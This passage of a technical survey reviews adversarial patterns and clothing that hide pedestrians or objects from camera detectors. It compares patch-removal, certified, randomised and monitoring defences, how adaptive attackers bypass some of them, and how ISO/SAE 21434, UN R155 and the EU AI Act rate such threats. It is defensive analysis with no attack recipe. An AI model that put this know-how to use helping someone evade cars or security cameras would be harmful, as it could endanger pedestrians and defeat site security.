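PBCAT lost less than one point on ordinary photographs. Against textured clothing, it doubled the best earlier score, while the ten defences without this kind of training barely worked. A detector trained with patches alone scored only 1.6 against the texture, so the broader $\Delta$ was essential.

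The clothing results come from computer-generated people placed in photographs. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are sufficient because patterns usually work less well once printed. Their only physical evidence is four videos in which the hardened detector found the wearers in most frames, but the team gives no detection rate. The protection also depends on the detector. On two other detector designs, PBCAT scored 26 against the camouflage clothing and 17 against the texture. The team did not test the YOLO family, which most patterned clothing from researchers and sellers is designed to fool.

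### Removing suspicious regions

Another approach leaves the detector unchanged and searches the image for regions that look like an adversarial patch, usually blacking them out before the detector runs. LGS looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, while SAC and NAPGuard use networks trained on examples of patches. NutNet uses a network trained to reconstruct ordinary images and flags any region it reconstructs badly. PAD looks for regions that don't fit their surroundings.

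Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences because earlier studies had used inconsistent tests. They ran 13 kinds of attack on 11 detectors and produced 94,000 images. The table shows average precision for people, and its figures for ordinary images come from the paper's supplement. The attacker in these tests knew the detector but not the defence.

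| Defence | Ordinary images | Average under attack | Worst case under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 30.7 | not given |
| NutNet | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| SAC | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 |

The three best defences have nearly equal averages, but PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a car. NutNet is among the fastest but loses about three points on ordinary images, partly because it misclassifies background as patches.

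A defence can locate patches accurately and still leave the detector unable to find the person. NAPGuard located patches best, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating patches. For a buyer, the number of people detected with the defence running is therefore a more useful measure than the number of patches found.

Defences that remove patches from an image can themselves hide people. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches with a phone, PAD often treated the person as part of the patch and erased both. Several defences that had done worse than PAD in the digital tests did better on these photographs. An owner who installed a patch-removing defence could miss people even without an attacker.

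Natural-looking patches, such as a picture of a dog, are harder for these defences to recognise, and SAC brought almost no improvement against them. But the undefended detector scored 71 to 73 against these patches, compared with 34 to 44 against three less natural kinds, so making the patches look natural also made them less effective at hiding people. Researchers had blamed the difficulty of recognising natural patches on their fine detail. The team found little difference in fine detail and concluded that natural patches differ too much from the examples the defences had learned.

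Retraining SAC on the more varied patches in the new collection raised its score against a patch left out of the training from 4 to 71. The test used fixed patches, so it doesn't show how well the retrained defence would work against an attacker who redesigned the patch in response.

### What a certificate promises

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof for a stated set of attacks. In the notation used earlier for patches, let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of permitted patch sizes and positions. A certificate for one object in one image states that

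$$\text{for every } r \in \mathcal{R} \text{ and every } x'', \text{ the detector finds the object in } x \odot r + x'' \odot (1-r).$$

The patch content $x''$ can be anything, including a pattern computed with full knowledge of the defence. No number of experiments could support a claim this strong.

ObjectSeeker, the defence by Xiang and colleagues, covers different parts of the image in turn and runs the detector on what remains. If one of the covers removes the whole patch, the patch cannot affect the detector's output on that version. The certificate applies if the detector can still find the object there.

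A jacket can exceed the certificate's size limit when its wearer approaches the camera. Suppose the certificate covers patches of up to 1 percent of a picture 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. By the earlier formula for distance, a jacket front measuring 60 by 70 centimetres fills about 0.8 percent of the picture at 5 metres and 2.3 percent at 3 metres. Even at 5 metres, a cover that removes the jacket also removes most of the body, so the detector may not see enough of the person to detect them.

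A certificate doesn't cover an object that the detector would miss even without an attack, or an attack outside the stated set, such as a laser aimed at LiDAR. Each certificate also applies to a single image, so certifying 80 percent of the images of a pedestrian doesn't prove that the car will stop for her.

Zheng and colleagues tested two defences on the YOLOv3 detector with one patch on each person, and measured an average precision of 69 with ObjectSeeker and 87 with NutNet. This comparison favours NutNet, because the attacker did not adapt to either defence and ObjectSeeker's certificate is most valuable against an attacker who does. But Wu and colleagues found that ObjectSeeker barely reduced the success rate of patches on cars, which stayed at 87 to 91 percent. They attribute this to the patches overlapping the target.

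Speed is also an obstacle, because ObjectSeeker took about 97 times as long per image as the undefended detector. Wu and colleagues ran other speed tests on a small onboard computer that processed 67 images a second without a defence. The same slowdown on that computer would mean one image every 1.4 seconds. A car at 35 mph travels 22 metres in that time, which is more than its hard-braking distance.

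### A detector that changes with every image

An attacker normally computes a pattern to fool one fixed detector. AdROD, a 2026 defence by Wu and colleagues, randomly generates variants of the detector while the car is driving. Each variant has slightly different parameters and its own way of rearranging the pixels in small blocks of the image. A pattern that fools the original detector is unlikely to fool all the variants.

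AdROD uses disagreement among the variants to decide which weak boxes to keep, because keeping every box would also keep every variant's false detections. If all variants give an area a low score, it is probably background. If some score it high and others low, a pattern may be hiding a real object there. This recovers some hidden objects without lowering the threshold for the whole image.

The defence has two modes. AdROD-I runs ten variants all the time. AdROD-II runs only the original detector until an object disappears abruptly, then starts the variants. The table gives the share of images in which the attack succeeded.

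| Test | Undefended | AdROD-I | AdROD-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches added digitally to people | 59–69% | 9–17% | not tested |
| Patches added digitally to cars | 87–91% | 25–29% | not tested |
| Printed patch on a stop sign, the team's own road test | 0–100%, depending on distance | 2.5% on average | 5.8% on average |
| Printed patches on a stop sign, recorded in an outside challenge | 72–76% | 22–31% | 34–35% |

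Attacks succeeded against AdROD-I about ten times as often in the outside challenge as in the team's own road test. The challenge camera had a wider view, so the sign appeared smaller. The defence still more than halved the attack's success rate, but a manufacturer should expect results closer to the challenge than to the road test. The team has not tested AdROD with printed patterns on people or vehicles.

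AdROD-I reduced average precision from 56.2 to 54.1 on ordinary images from a harder set of photographs with many kinds of object. It also slowed the small computer from 67 images a second to about 5. AdROD-II runs at almost full speed without an attack and averages about 14 images a second under attack.

In a simulated approach to a patched stop sign, neither AdROD mode missed the sign at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, AdROD-II occasionally missed it because the car had less time to establish a track before the sign disappeared. AdROD-I never missed it, even when the simulated car processed only five images a second. These speeds are all below 25 mph, so the results do not cover faster roads.

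### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker designs the attack against both the detector and its defence. Zheng and colleagues found that such attacks could bypass many existing defences. SAC failed easily. LGS did too, because an attacker can also optimise the pattern for smoothness. PAD held up relatively well.

PAD may be less resilient than it appeared in testing. The team could not compute gradients through it, so they instead made the patch blend in with its surroundings. A better substitute for the gradients might produce a stronger attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in their 2018 paper *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* that a defence can seem strong because the testers' method of attack failed.

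The same defence can score very differently in two studies. Against the patterned card, NAPGuard raised average precision from 34 to 74 in the benchmark's ordinary test, but only from 37 to 47 in the adaptive test by Li and colleagues. SAC reached 52 in the first test and 57 in the second, even though the benchmark's own adaptive attack defeated it easily. The studies used different detectors, but these figures suggest that attacks called "adaptive" vary widely in strength.

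Wu and colleagues tested AdROD against an attacker who knew everything except the random numbers the car draws while driving. The attacker generated sample variants and looked for one pattern that fooled them all. Success against stop signs rose only from 19.5 to 25.7 percent. Training on ten variants instead of two made the attack weaker, which the team takes as a sign that a single pattern can't easily fool so many detectors. Suppressing the disagreement between variants did not help the attacker either. These results are good evidence that AdROD resists such attacks, but they come from its designers and are not a proof. The resistance also depends on the car drawing random numbers that nobody can predict.

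### Why a missing object is hard to flag

A monitor can examine a false or wrongly labelled box, but there may be no box to examine when the detector misses a pedestrian. An empty road is normal, so the absence of a box is not suspicious on its own. To flag a missed pedestrian, the monitor needs some other reason to expect a person there.

Several well-known monitors were not built to notice missing objects. PercepGuard, described by Man, Muller and colleagues in *That Person Moves Like A Car* (2023), checks whether an object's movement fits its label. It predicts a class from the shape and movement of the boxes in a track, and raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the detector's label. For example, an object labeled "person" that keeps pace with a fast car is probably a vehicle with a misleading pattern on it.

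PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks in road experiments. Its detection rate fell to 85.6 percent against an adaptive attacker, but returned to 99 percent in simulation once PercepGuard also used the speed of the car and its surroundings. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) retested PercepGuard on 147 attack sequences and measured an F1 score of 0.78. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, and a perfect score is 1. The retest was not neutral, because the same paper presents a rival defence that scored slightly higher, but it suggests that the original figures were somewhat favourable.

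*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses more physical evidence. It estimates an object's size and position in three dimensions, then considers its texture, movement and interactions with other objects. It detected and corrected more than 99 percent of wrong labels in tests that included a real car, though the team calls it "not bulletproof" against attackers who know about it. *VOGUES* instead checks whether the visible parts of an object fit the detector's and tracker's results. It caught 96.8 percent of attacks, with false alarms in 3.3 percent of cases.

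PercepGuard and PhySense could help if a pattern made a detector label a pedestrian "dog", but they have nothing to check if the detector never draws a box around the pedestrian. A monitor that finds arms and legs independently of the detector, as *VOGUES* might, could in principle flag body parts that belong to no detected person, but the published detection rate for *VOGUES* doesn't measure that.

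### Reasons to expect an object

The most accessible evidence of a missing object is the detector's earlier output. A pedestrian detected a moment ago should either still be there or have left in a plausible way. Wu and colleagues observe that objects usually disappear gradually, shrinking with distance or moving behind something. AdROD-II therefore checks for boxes that vanish abruptly. It predicts where the object should be and starts its variants if the object stays missing for three images.

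A limit of three images is a compromise. Lowering it to one cut the attack's success rate in the road test from 5.8 to 3.3 percent, but almost every brief lapse by the detector then triggered the defence. Raising it to five increased the success rate to 7.9 percent. Trackers already use prediction to bridge gaps in detection, but a monitor also flags them as possible signs of trouble.

This check, like a tracker's memory, protects only objects that the detector has already found. In the team's road test, the patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres, so AdROD-II had time to start tracking the sign. In the 2023 simulations by Wang, Luo and colleagues, the same attack design, SysAdv, usually kept the car from starting a track, so such a monitor would have had no track to check. Whether this kind of monitor works therefore depends on the distance at which the pattern takes effect, which varies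 with the camera and detector.

A monitor can also notice a missing object that had no box in earlier images. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *PhyScout*, track small distinctive points in the picture, such as corners and edges. Their software works out where each point lies in space, predicts where it should appear in the next image and measures the error. The points on a pedestrian's body remain even when a pattern removes her box. *PhyScout* explicitly covers hidden obstacles and the flickering that occurs when an attack works only at some distances and angles. The team reports detecting attacks within a tenth of a second on an ordinary processor. Walls, shadows and parked bicycles also produce such points, so the monitor still has to determine which ones should have a box.

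DetectorGuard addresses the same gap within a single image by comparing the detector's boxes with a separate, more robust estimate of where objects are. It raises an alert if an apparent object has no box. Like ObjectSeeker's certificate, DetectorGuard's covers only limited patches.

Monitors can also check for missing objects by comparing overlapping cameras. If the left camera's detector finds a pedestrian in an area that the centre camera also covers, the centre camera's detector should find her too. The monitor in *AD$^2$* compares images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments, and is trained on examples to recognize a consistent set. This is suited to detecting attacks that disturb one camera, but cameras with the same detector and similar views may all miss a person in a patterned jacket, leaving no inconsistency to detect. Cameras can also be compared only where their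 views overlap.

Disagreement between sensors is better evidence of a missing object because a printed pattern rarely affects them equally. LiDAR points in the shape of a person, with no matching camera box, are a specific reason to check that area again. As with fusion, this works only if the software keeps the unmatched points.

### How many alarms would be real

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a car encounters one hiding attack per million driving hours. A monitor catches 95 percent of attacks and gives one false alarm per thousand hours. Over a million hours it produces 0.95 real alarms and 1,000 false ones on average, so the share of alarms that are real is

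$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 1000} \approx \frac{1}{1050}.$$

Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real attacks to only about one in 1,000, while making false alarms 100 times rarer would raise it to about one in 12. When attacks are rare, engineers improve the monitor's credibility far more by reducing false alarms than by catching the last few attacks.

One false alarm per thousand hours is already demanding, since at 20 images a second it allows only one mistake in 72 million images. PercepGuard's published false alarm rate is up to 5 percent. If 5 percent applied to each tracked object, a car that tracked 100 objects an hour would get five false alarms in that time. Requiring the problem to persist, or a different sensor to confirm it, would reduce the number but also delay or block some real alarms.

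Ordinary failures strengthen the case for a monitor, as they do for an independent braking channel. If the detector dangerously lost an object in glare or darkness 100 times per million hours and the monitor caught 95 percent of those losses, about one alarm in 11 would be worth acting on.

### What a car should do with an alarm

With so many false alarms, the best first response is a cheap one.

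| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Benefit if a person is really there |
|---|---|---|
| Run extra detectors | Computing power for a moment | May find her again almost immediately |
| Save a record | Storage, and images of bystanders | None during the event; helps find the cause later |
| Slow down gently | A short delay | More time to find her and less distance needed to stop |
| Ask a remote operator | Staff time and perhaps a stationary car | A human can recognise her |
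| Brake hard | Possible injury or a collision from behind | The best chance of stopping in time |

AdROD-II uses the first response. It can react after three missed images because a false alarm only takes up some processing time, and the car drives on normally. If the extra detectors find nothing, the software eventually warns that the defence has failed. This warning could mean either that the attack has defeated those detectors too or that the object was never there.

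Slowing down is a reasonable next step when the missing object was in or near the car's path. Going from 35 to 25 mph halves the hard-braking distance. Hard braking needs stronger evidence. If only one alarm in 1,050 is real, hard braking is not quite justified under the earlier rule for an independent braking channel, even if a collision is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless stop. An alarm that LiDAR supports could justify braking much sooner.

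Like an attentive driver, a remote operator could recognise the person, but the operator may not have enough time to respond. A car at 25 mph travels more than 100 metres in ten seconds, so it must slow or stop before it alerts the operator. The operators' workload seems manageable, since a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would produce about ten false alarms a day at the illustrative rate.

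Records are more useful when the operator combines them across a fleet. One lost object on a street corner is probably a fault, but if five cars lose an object on the same corner in a day, something there is causing it. It may be a pattern or a reflection, and either deserves an inspection. This method works against a patch left on a wall or a parked van, but not against a pedestrian who passes once.

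Automatic responses also give attackers a new target. Someone who wants to stop robotaxis could try to trigger the monitor, just as protesters have stopped them with traffic cones. A car that stops in its lane at every alarm would be easy to exploit this way, but the attacker would gain nothing if the car responded only by running extra detectors.

### Checks at a surveillance site

A guard can usually dismiss a false alarm at a warehouse in a few seconds, so a site can tolerate far more of them than a car can. The guard can also recognise an intruder the detector missed. But guards often see only the clips that the software selects, and that person may never appear in them.

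Motion detection can select footage without first recognizing a person. It compares the current image with an earlier one and triggers when enough pixels change. A patterned jacket moving across a yard changes pixels just as a plain one does. Rain, headlights, branches and foxes also change pixels, which is why many owners added person detection.

Manual review is practical only if there are few enough clips. If each of 20 cameras records 200 movements a night and a guard needs ten seconds to review each one, the review takes about 11 hours. If the owner keeps only large movements inside the fence after closing time, and these are 5 percent of the total, it takes about 33 minutes.

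A simple motion detector may miss a creeping person because little changes between one image and the next. Creeping also worked best against the person detector in Huang and colleagues' tests, so both detectors may fail at the same time. Comparing each image with one of the empty yard from several minutes earlier makes a creeping person easier to notice, but moving shadows then cause more false alarms.

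Overlapping cameras are easier to compare at a fixed site than in a car because they stay in place and the owner can map which parts of the site each one covers. If the system detects a person at the gate in one camera's picture but not in another's that shows the gate clearly, it can send both pictures to a guard.

Dela Cruz and colleagues call surveillance defences fragmented, because a method that works for one kind of attack or sensor often fails with another camera or at another distance. They recommend several partial checks: hardening the detector, watching for broken tracks, and looking for disagreements between visible and thermal cameras. They also recommend testing on the equipment in use, since many apparent improvements disappear when the camera changes. In a fenced yard, a door contact or a beam across the gate can add a check that doesn't depend on appearance and records no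 pictures.

The extra checks also affect people who are not intruders, because recording every movement stores more footage of passers-by, which human reviewers then watch. Few people have reason to object to this in a locked yard at night, but in a public square it would extend the surveillance that people such as Weckert are protesting against. An owner can limit the harm by restricting review to closed areas and hours and by deleting clips quickly.

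Software that searches for adversarial patterns could draw attention to everyone in a patterned shirt, including people who wear one for privacy or because they like it. An owner who only wants to know whether someone has entered a restricted yard can avoid this by flagging unexplained movement there, whatever the person is wearing.

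## How the threat is rated and regulated

Car makers have to guard against many kinds of attack, from stolen keys to hijacked software updates, and must decide how much effort to spend on threats such as clothing patterned to hide its wearer from cameras. The industry's usual method comes from ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). Engineers rate how much harm an attack could do and how easy it would be, then combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. In Europe, the authorities also use these ratings to help choose what to test.

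### Impact and feasibility

The rating starts from a damage scenario, which the standard defines as an "adverse consequence involving a vehicle or vehicle function and affecting a road user". Engineers rate its impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy as negligible, moderate, major or severe. Life-threatening or fatal injuries are rated severe.

For feasibility, the standard offers three example methods. The most detailed one adds up points for the effort an attacker needs, so a low total means an easy attack. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, set out the example values:

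| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find a weakness and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

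A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. In the standard's example matrix, an attack with severe impact has a risk value of 2 if its feasibility is very low, 3 if low, 4 if medium and 5 if high. With major impact, each value is one lower.

The other two methods are poorly suited to printed patterns. Breier and Hou show that both rate the feasibility of any attack that needs physical access as very low, however weak the product's defences are. The simplest method considers only the route of the attack. Engineers could disagree about the route when a pattern never touches the car. If they call it "physical" because the pattern is an object, feasibility is very low and a severe attack has a risk value of 2. If they call it "adjacent" because the pattern works from nearby, feasibility is medium and the risk value is 4.

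### Two rated scenarios

In the first scenario, an intruder in patterned clothing walks through the monitored entrance of a warehouse without setting off the person alarm. ISO/SAE 21434 covers only series-production road vehicles, so it applies here by analogy, with the site owner in place of the road user. The impact is rated major because the theft would be costly. In the second scenario, someone places a heavy object on a road, and its pattern or shape makes a car's detector miss it. The impact is rated severe because the collision could kill someone.

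The scores below are the author's illustration, not published ratings. They estimate the effort needed to get through the whole entrance without triggering an alarm, or to make the car hit the object.

| Scenario and access | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total and feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance: attacker buys the same camera | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 14, medium | 3 |
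| Entrance: attack needs the detector's secret internals | 1 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 22, low | 2 |
| Entrance: the internals are public | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11, high | 4 |
| Entrance: a thermal camera can also raise the alarm | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 23, low | 2 |
| Road: attacker rents the same car | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 18, medium | 4 |
| Road: attack needs the detector's secret internals | 1 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 26, very low | 2 |
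| Road: the internals are public | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 15, medium | 4 |
| Road: LiDAR can also trigger the brakes | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 23, low | 3 |

White-box access can raise or lower the total. If an attack works only with secret internals, obtaining them adds 11 points. If anyone can download the model, the internals add no points, and having them lowers the total by shortening the work from a month to a week.

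When several attacks lead to the same harm, the standard's example uses the highest feasibility among them. An intruder who can't obtain the model's secret internals can still buy the camera and test patterns on it, so the entrance scenario stays at medium. Keeping the model secret helps the owner only if no easier attack leads to the same harm.

Ratings can exaggerate the protection gained by keeping a model secret. In *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues rated 35 published attacks with a version of this method that omits elapsed time. They gave 11 points to any attack that required white-box knowledge. Partly because of those points, SIB, the stop-sign attack by Zhao and colleagues, received low feasibility and a risk value of 2. But in the production-car tests, SIB fooled one car without access to that car's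 model. Without the 11 points, it would have high feasibility and a risk value of 4, though "high" may overstate the feasibility of an attack that fooled no other car.

*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) reports a similar effect for a different kind of attack. Removing the need for confidential design data lowered the attack's effort score by 13 points and raised its feasibility rating by two levels, but did not change its impact.

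The rows with a second sensor apply when either sensor can raise the alarm or trigger the brakes on its own. The attacker must then fool both, which takes several specialists and a custom-made garment or object, so feasibility falls to low. If both sensors must agree before the system acts, fooling the camera is enough, and the second sensor doesn't lower the feasibility rating.

Some scoring rules also leave out the added difficulty of fooling a second sensor. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) scores an attack by its hardest step alone. If fooling each of two sensors were a separate step worth 14 points, the whole attack would still score 14. The second sensor would raise the score only if engineers rated fooling both at the same moment as a single, harder step.

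### Where experts could differ

Elapsed time could cause the largest disagreement, because its points rise from 4 to 17 when the work takes more than a month. If the intruder needed six weeks of trials instead of four, the first entrance score would rise from 14 to 27, and feasibility would fall from medium to very low. If the work instead needed someone proficient rather than an expert, the score would fall from 14 to 11, and feasibility would rise to high. No published test shows a garment getting its wearer past a commercial person alarm, so the estimate of a month is a guess.

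Experts also have to decide whose effort to rate. Breier and Hou distinguish the first attacker, who must find a method, from followers who copy it. They recommend rating the follower, because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade. If somebody sold a garment that reliably defeated this camera, a buyer might score only 4, all for the window of opportunity. The case for rating the follower is weaker for patterns than for the hardware flaws Breier and Hou studied, unless the camera rarely gets software updates.

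None of the five factors measures how often an attack works. One analyst might rate the effort of causing a single missed frame and another the effort of causing a collision, so both could follow the method correctly and reach very different totals. Analysts also disagree about the window of opportunity, according to industry criticism that Breier and Hou cite.

Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, studied machine learning in autonomous vehicles and concluded that no single value can represent an attacker's effort, so they recommend interpreting four separate values. A manufacturer that uses the standard's total can at least publish the five scores beside it, so a reviewer can see which judgement determined the result.

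A revised standard is unlikely to settle these disagreements soon. In *ISO/SAE 21434 2nd edition* (2025), Eaton expected work on the new edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years.

### Malice and ordinary limitations

ISO/SAE 21434 defines an attack as a "set of deliberate actions". A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It deals with systems that work as built but still perform too poorly to be safe, such as a detector that misses pedestrians in low sun. It excludes cybersecurity threats.

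Suppose a car's detector misses a woman in a brightly patterned jacket as she crosses a car park. If she bought the jacket because she liked the colours, the case belongs under the safety standard ISO 21448, because nobody has attacked the car. Safety engineers would call the jacket a triggering condition, a circumstance that sets off the unsafe behaviour. If somebody tricked her into wearing it so that the car would hit her, the case belongs under the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434. If she wore it to avoid the car park's security camera, the camera's owner would treat this as an attack, but the car maker would treat it as a safety problem because she wasn't trying to deceive the car.

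The detector could receive the same image in all three cases, and the remedy could also be the same, such as better training or another sensor. The risk estimate differs because safety engineers consider how often a condition occurs by chance. If one pedestrian in a million happens to wear a jacket with such a pattern, it adds little to a safety estimate, but an attacker who finds the same weakness can put the jacket in front of a car on purpose.

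Safety and security engineers therefore need to share their findings. If a safety team records that a detector missed someone in a fancy-dress costume, an attacker could copy that costume. Security teams should check whether ordinary shops sell prints similar to those used in an attack, even if they consider the attack too difficult.

### UN Regulation No. 155

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets out the main binding rules on vehicle cybersecurity in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the security company VicOne. A manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system and an "exhaustive risk assessment" to get type approval, the official permission to sell a model.

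The assessment must cover the threats listed in Annex 5 "as well as any other relevant risk". Two entries in the annex come close to physical attacks on perception. One is "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", which fits a laser aimed at a LiDAR fairly well. The other is manipulating the information a sensor collects, and the annex gives the example of a magnet used to tamper with a gearbox sensor. Neither entry fits a patterned jacket well, because the camera records the jacket correctly and the detector then makes the error.

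The regulation can be read to cover the jacket, because its definition of cybersecurity includes protecting the vehicle's functions, and avoiding pedestrians is one of them. A manufacturer could argue that the jacket is outside the regulation, because the same definition specifies protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022) records that the responsible UN working party noted a workshop's conclusion that Annex 5 should not become a checklist. This supports the broader reading, under which a manufacturer should at least assess hiding attacks.

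Before approval, the manufacturer must carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing to verify the effectiveness of the security measures implemented". This duty does not require it to test against patterns if it has implemented no measure against them. The authorities also test a sample of the measures, focusing on risks that the assessment rates as high. A disputed judgement that lowers the road scenario from 4 to 2 could therefore also make an official test less likely.

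After approval, manufacturers must keep monitoring for attacks and weaknesses and report the results at least once a year. The monitoring and reports should cover any attack that researchers have shown can fool a production car, even if nobody has used it on a road.

UNECE lists ISO/SAE 21434 and an earlier version of ISO 21448 in a footnote as examples of what approval staff should know, but it does not require manufacturers to use ISO/SAE 21434.

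### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, "where appropriate", against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act also calls adversarial examples or model evasion. Another paragraph of the article covers errors and faults in the system or its environment, so the Act distinguishes attacks from faults in roughly the same way as the two ISO standards.

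These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. As of October 2026, Article 15 does not yet bind any provider of a high-risk system.

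Article 15 will not apply directly to ordinary cars on either date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the 2028 date applies to products under Section A of the Act's Annex I. EU law on vehicle type approval is listed in Section B, and Article 2 exempts high-risk systems in Section B products from most of the Act, including Article 15. The European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future type-approval rules for AI safety components.

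Most person alarms will also fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. Annex III lists the stand-alone high-risk uses, including remote biometric identification, where software compares people with a database to identify them. A detector that only reports "person" does not do this, but it could still count as high-risk if it is part of a face-recognition system or a safety component in managing road traffic or certain utilities. The Commission has published draft guidelines on these classifications, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, so it may become clearer how borderline products will be treated.

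Cuatrecasas notes that if at least one unit of a type and model was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, other units of the same type and model can share its grace period. A face-recognition camera first sold in 2027 could therefore stay on sale after the deadline without meeting Article 15, if its design did not change significantly.

### The United States and number plates

The United States is not party to the agreement behind UN Regulation No. 155 and has no equivalent federal requirement. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which deals specifically with cybersecurity. NHTSA's 2022 cybersecurity guidance, which is not binding, says manufacturers should consider altered road signs, blinded cameras and inputs that cause false positives in machine learning. False positives result from appearing attacks, so the guidance is less explicit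 about hiding attacks.

NHTSA can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. This power could cover a car that repeatedly fails to detect people in certain clothes, whether or not anyone intended the failure. But NHTSA can use it only after somebody has discovered the problem, and it does not require manufacturers to test for the problem with adversarial patterns.

American law is much more specific about number plates. In Florida, Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 253* (2025) made it an offence to buy or possess a "license plate obscuring device". The definition includes devices for "interfering with the ability to record the primary features or details" of a plate. The Florida Senate summary gives three levels of offence:

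| Conduct | Offence |
|---|---|
| Buying or possessing a device | Second-degree misdemeanour |
| Making, selling or distributing one | First-degree misdemeanour |
| Using one to help commit a crime or avoid arrest for it | Third-degree felony |

A law that took effect on 1 October 2025 makes it a second-degree misdemeanour to alter a licence plate so that it can't be read clearly, punishable by up to 60 days in jail and a $500 fine, according to WIOD's *New License Plate Law Imposes Stricter Penalties For Obscured Plates* (2025).

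These offences cover interference with the plate, not with detection of the car, so a patterned shirt is clearly outside them. A car wrap such as Swearingen's is a harder case if it leaves the plate uncovered but stops a plate reader from finding the vehicle. A prosecutor might argue that the wrap interferes with recording the plate, while the driver could reply that the plate is legible. The outcome would probably depend on whether a court considers a wrap a "device" and on what the driver intended.

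### Classifying attacks and testing for them

NIST's taxonomy classifies a hiding attack as evasion, which means changing a model's input after training to cause an error. It counts as an attack on integrity because the system keeps running but gives a wrong result. Evasion includes both wearing a patterned shirt and altering a few pixels in an image file.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, divides this kind of attack into steps. An intruder who uses a publicly available detector to design a pattern, then wears it past a camera, would use at least three of the catalogue's techniques: crafting adversarial data, gaining access to the physical environment the model observes, and evading the model. The separate entries help a defender look for places to interrupt the attack. For example, a site owner can't stop someone from computing a pattern at home but can control who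 enters the site.

NIST and MITRE provide shared names for attacks, which a manufacturer can use to describe a hiding attack in its risk assessment. Neither imposes legal duties or sets a test that a car or alarm must pass.

Neither UN Regulation No. 155 nor Article 15 requires anyone to send a person in patterned clothing past a car or security camera, and neither sets a maximum success rate for the attack. Neither specifies whether testers should assume an adaptive attacker, or whether a wrong label counts as a missed person. A car maker might satisfy the approval authority with a written argument that the attack is too difficult. A warehouse owner who wants evidence about an ordinary person-detection alarm will usually have to write a test into the purchase contract, specifying the number of crossings, the clothing and the share of crossings that must set off the alarm.
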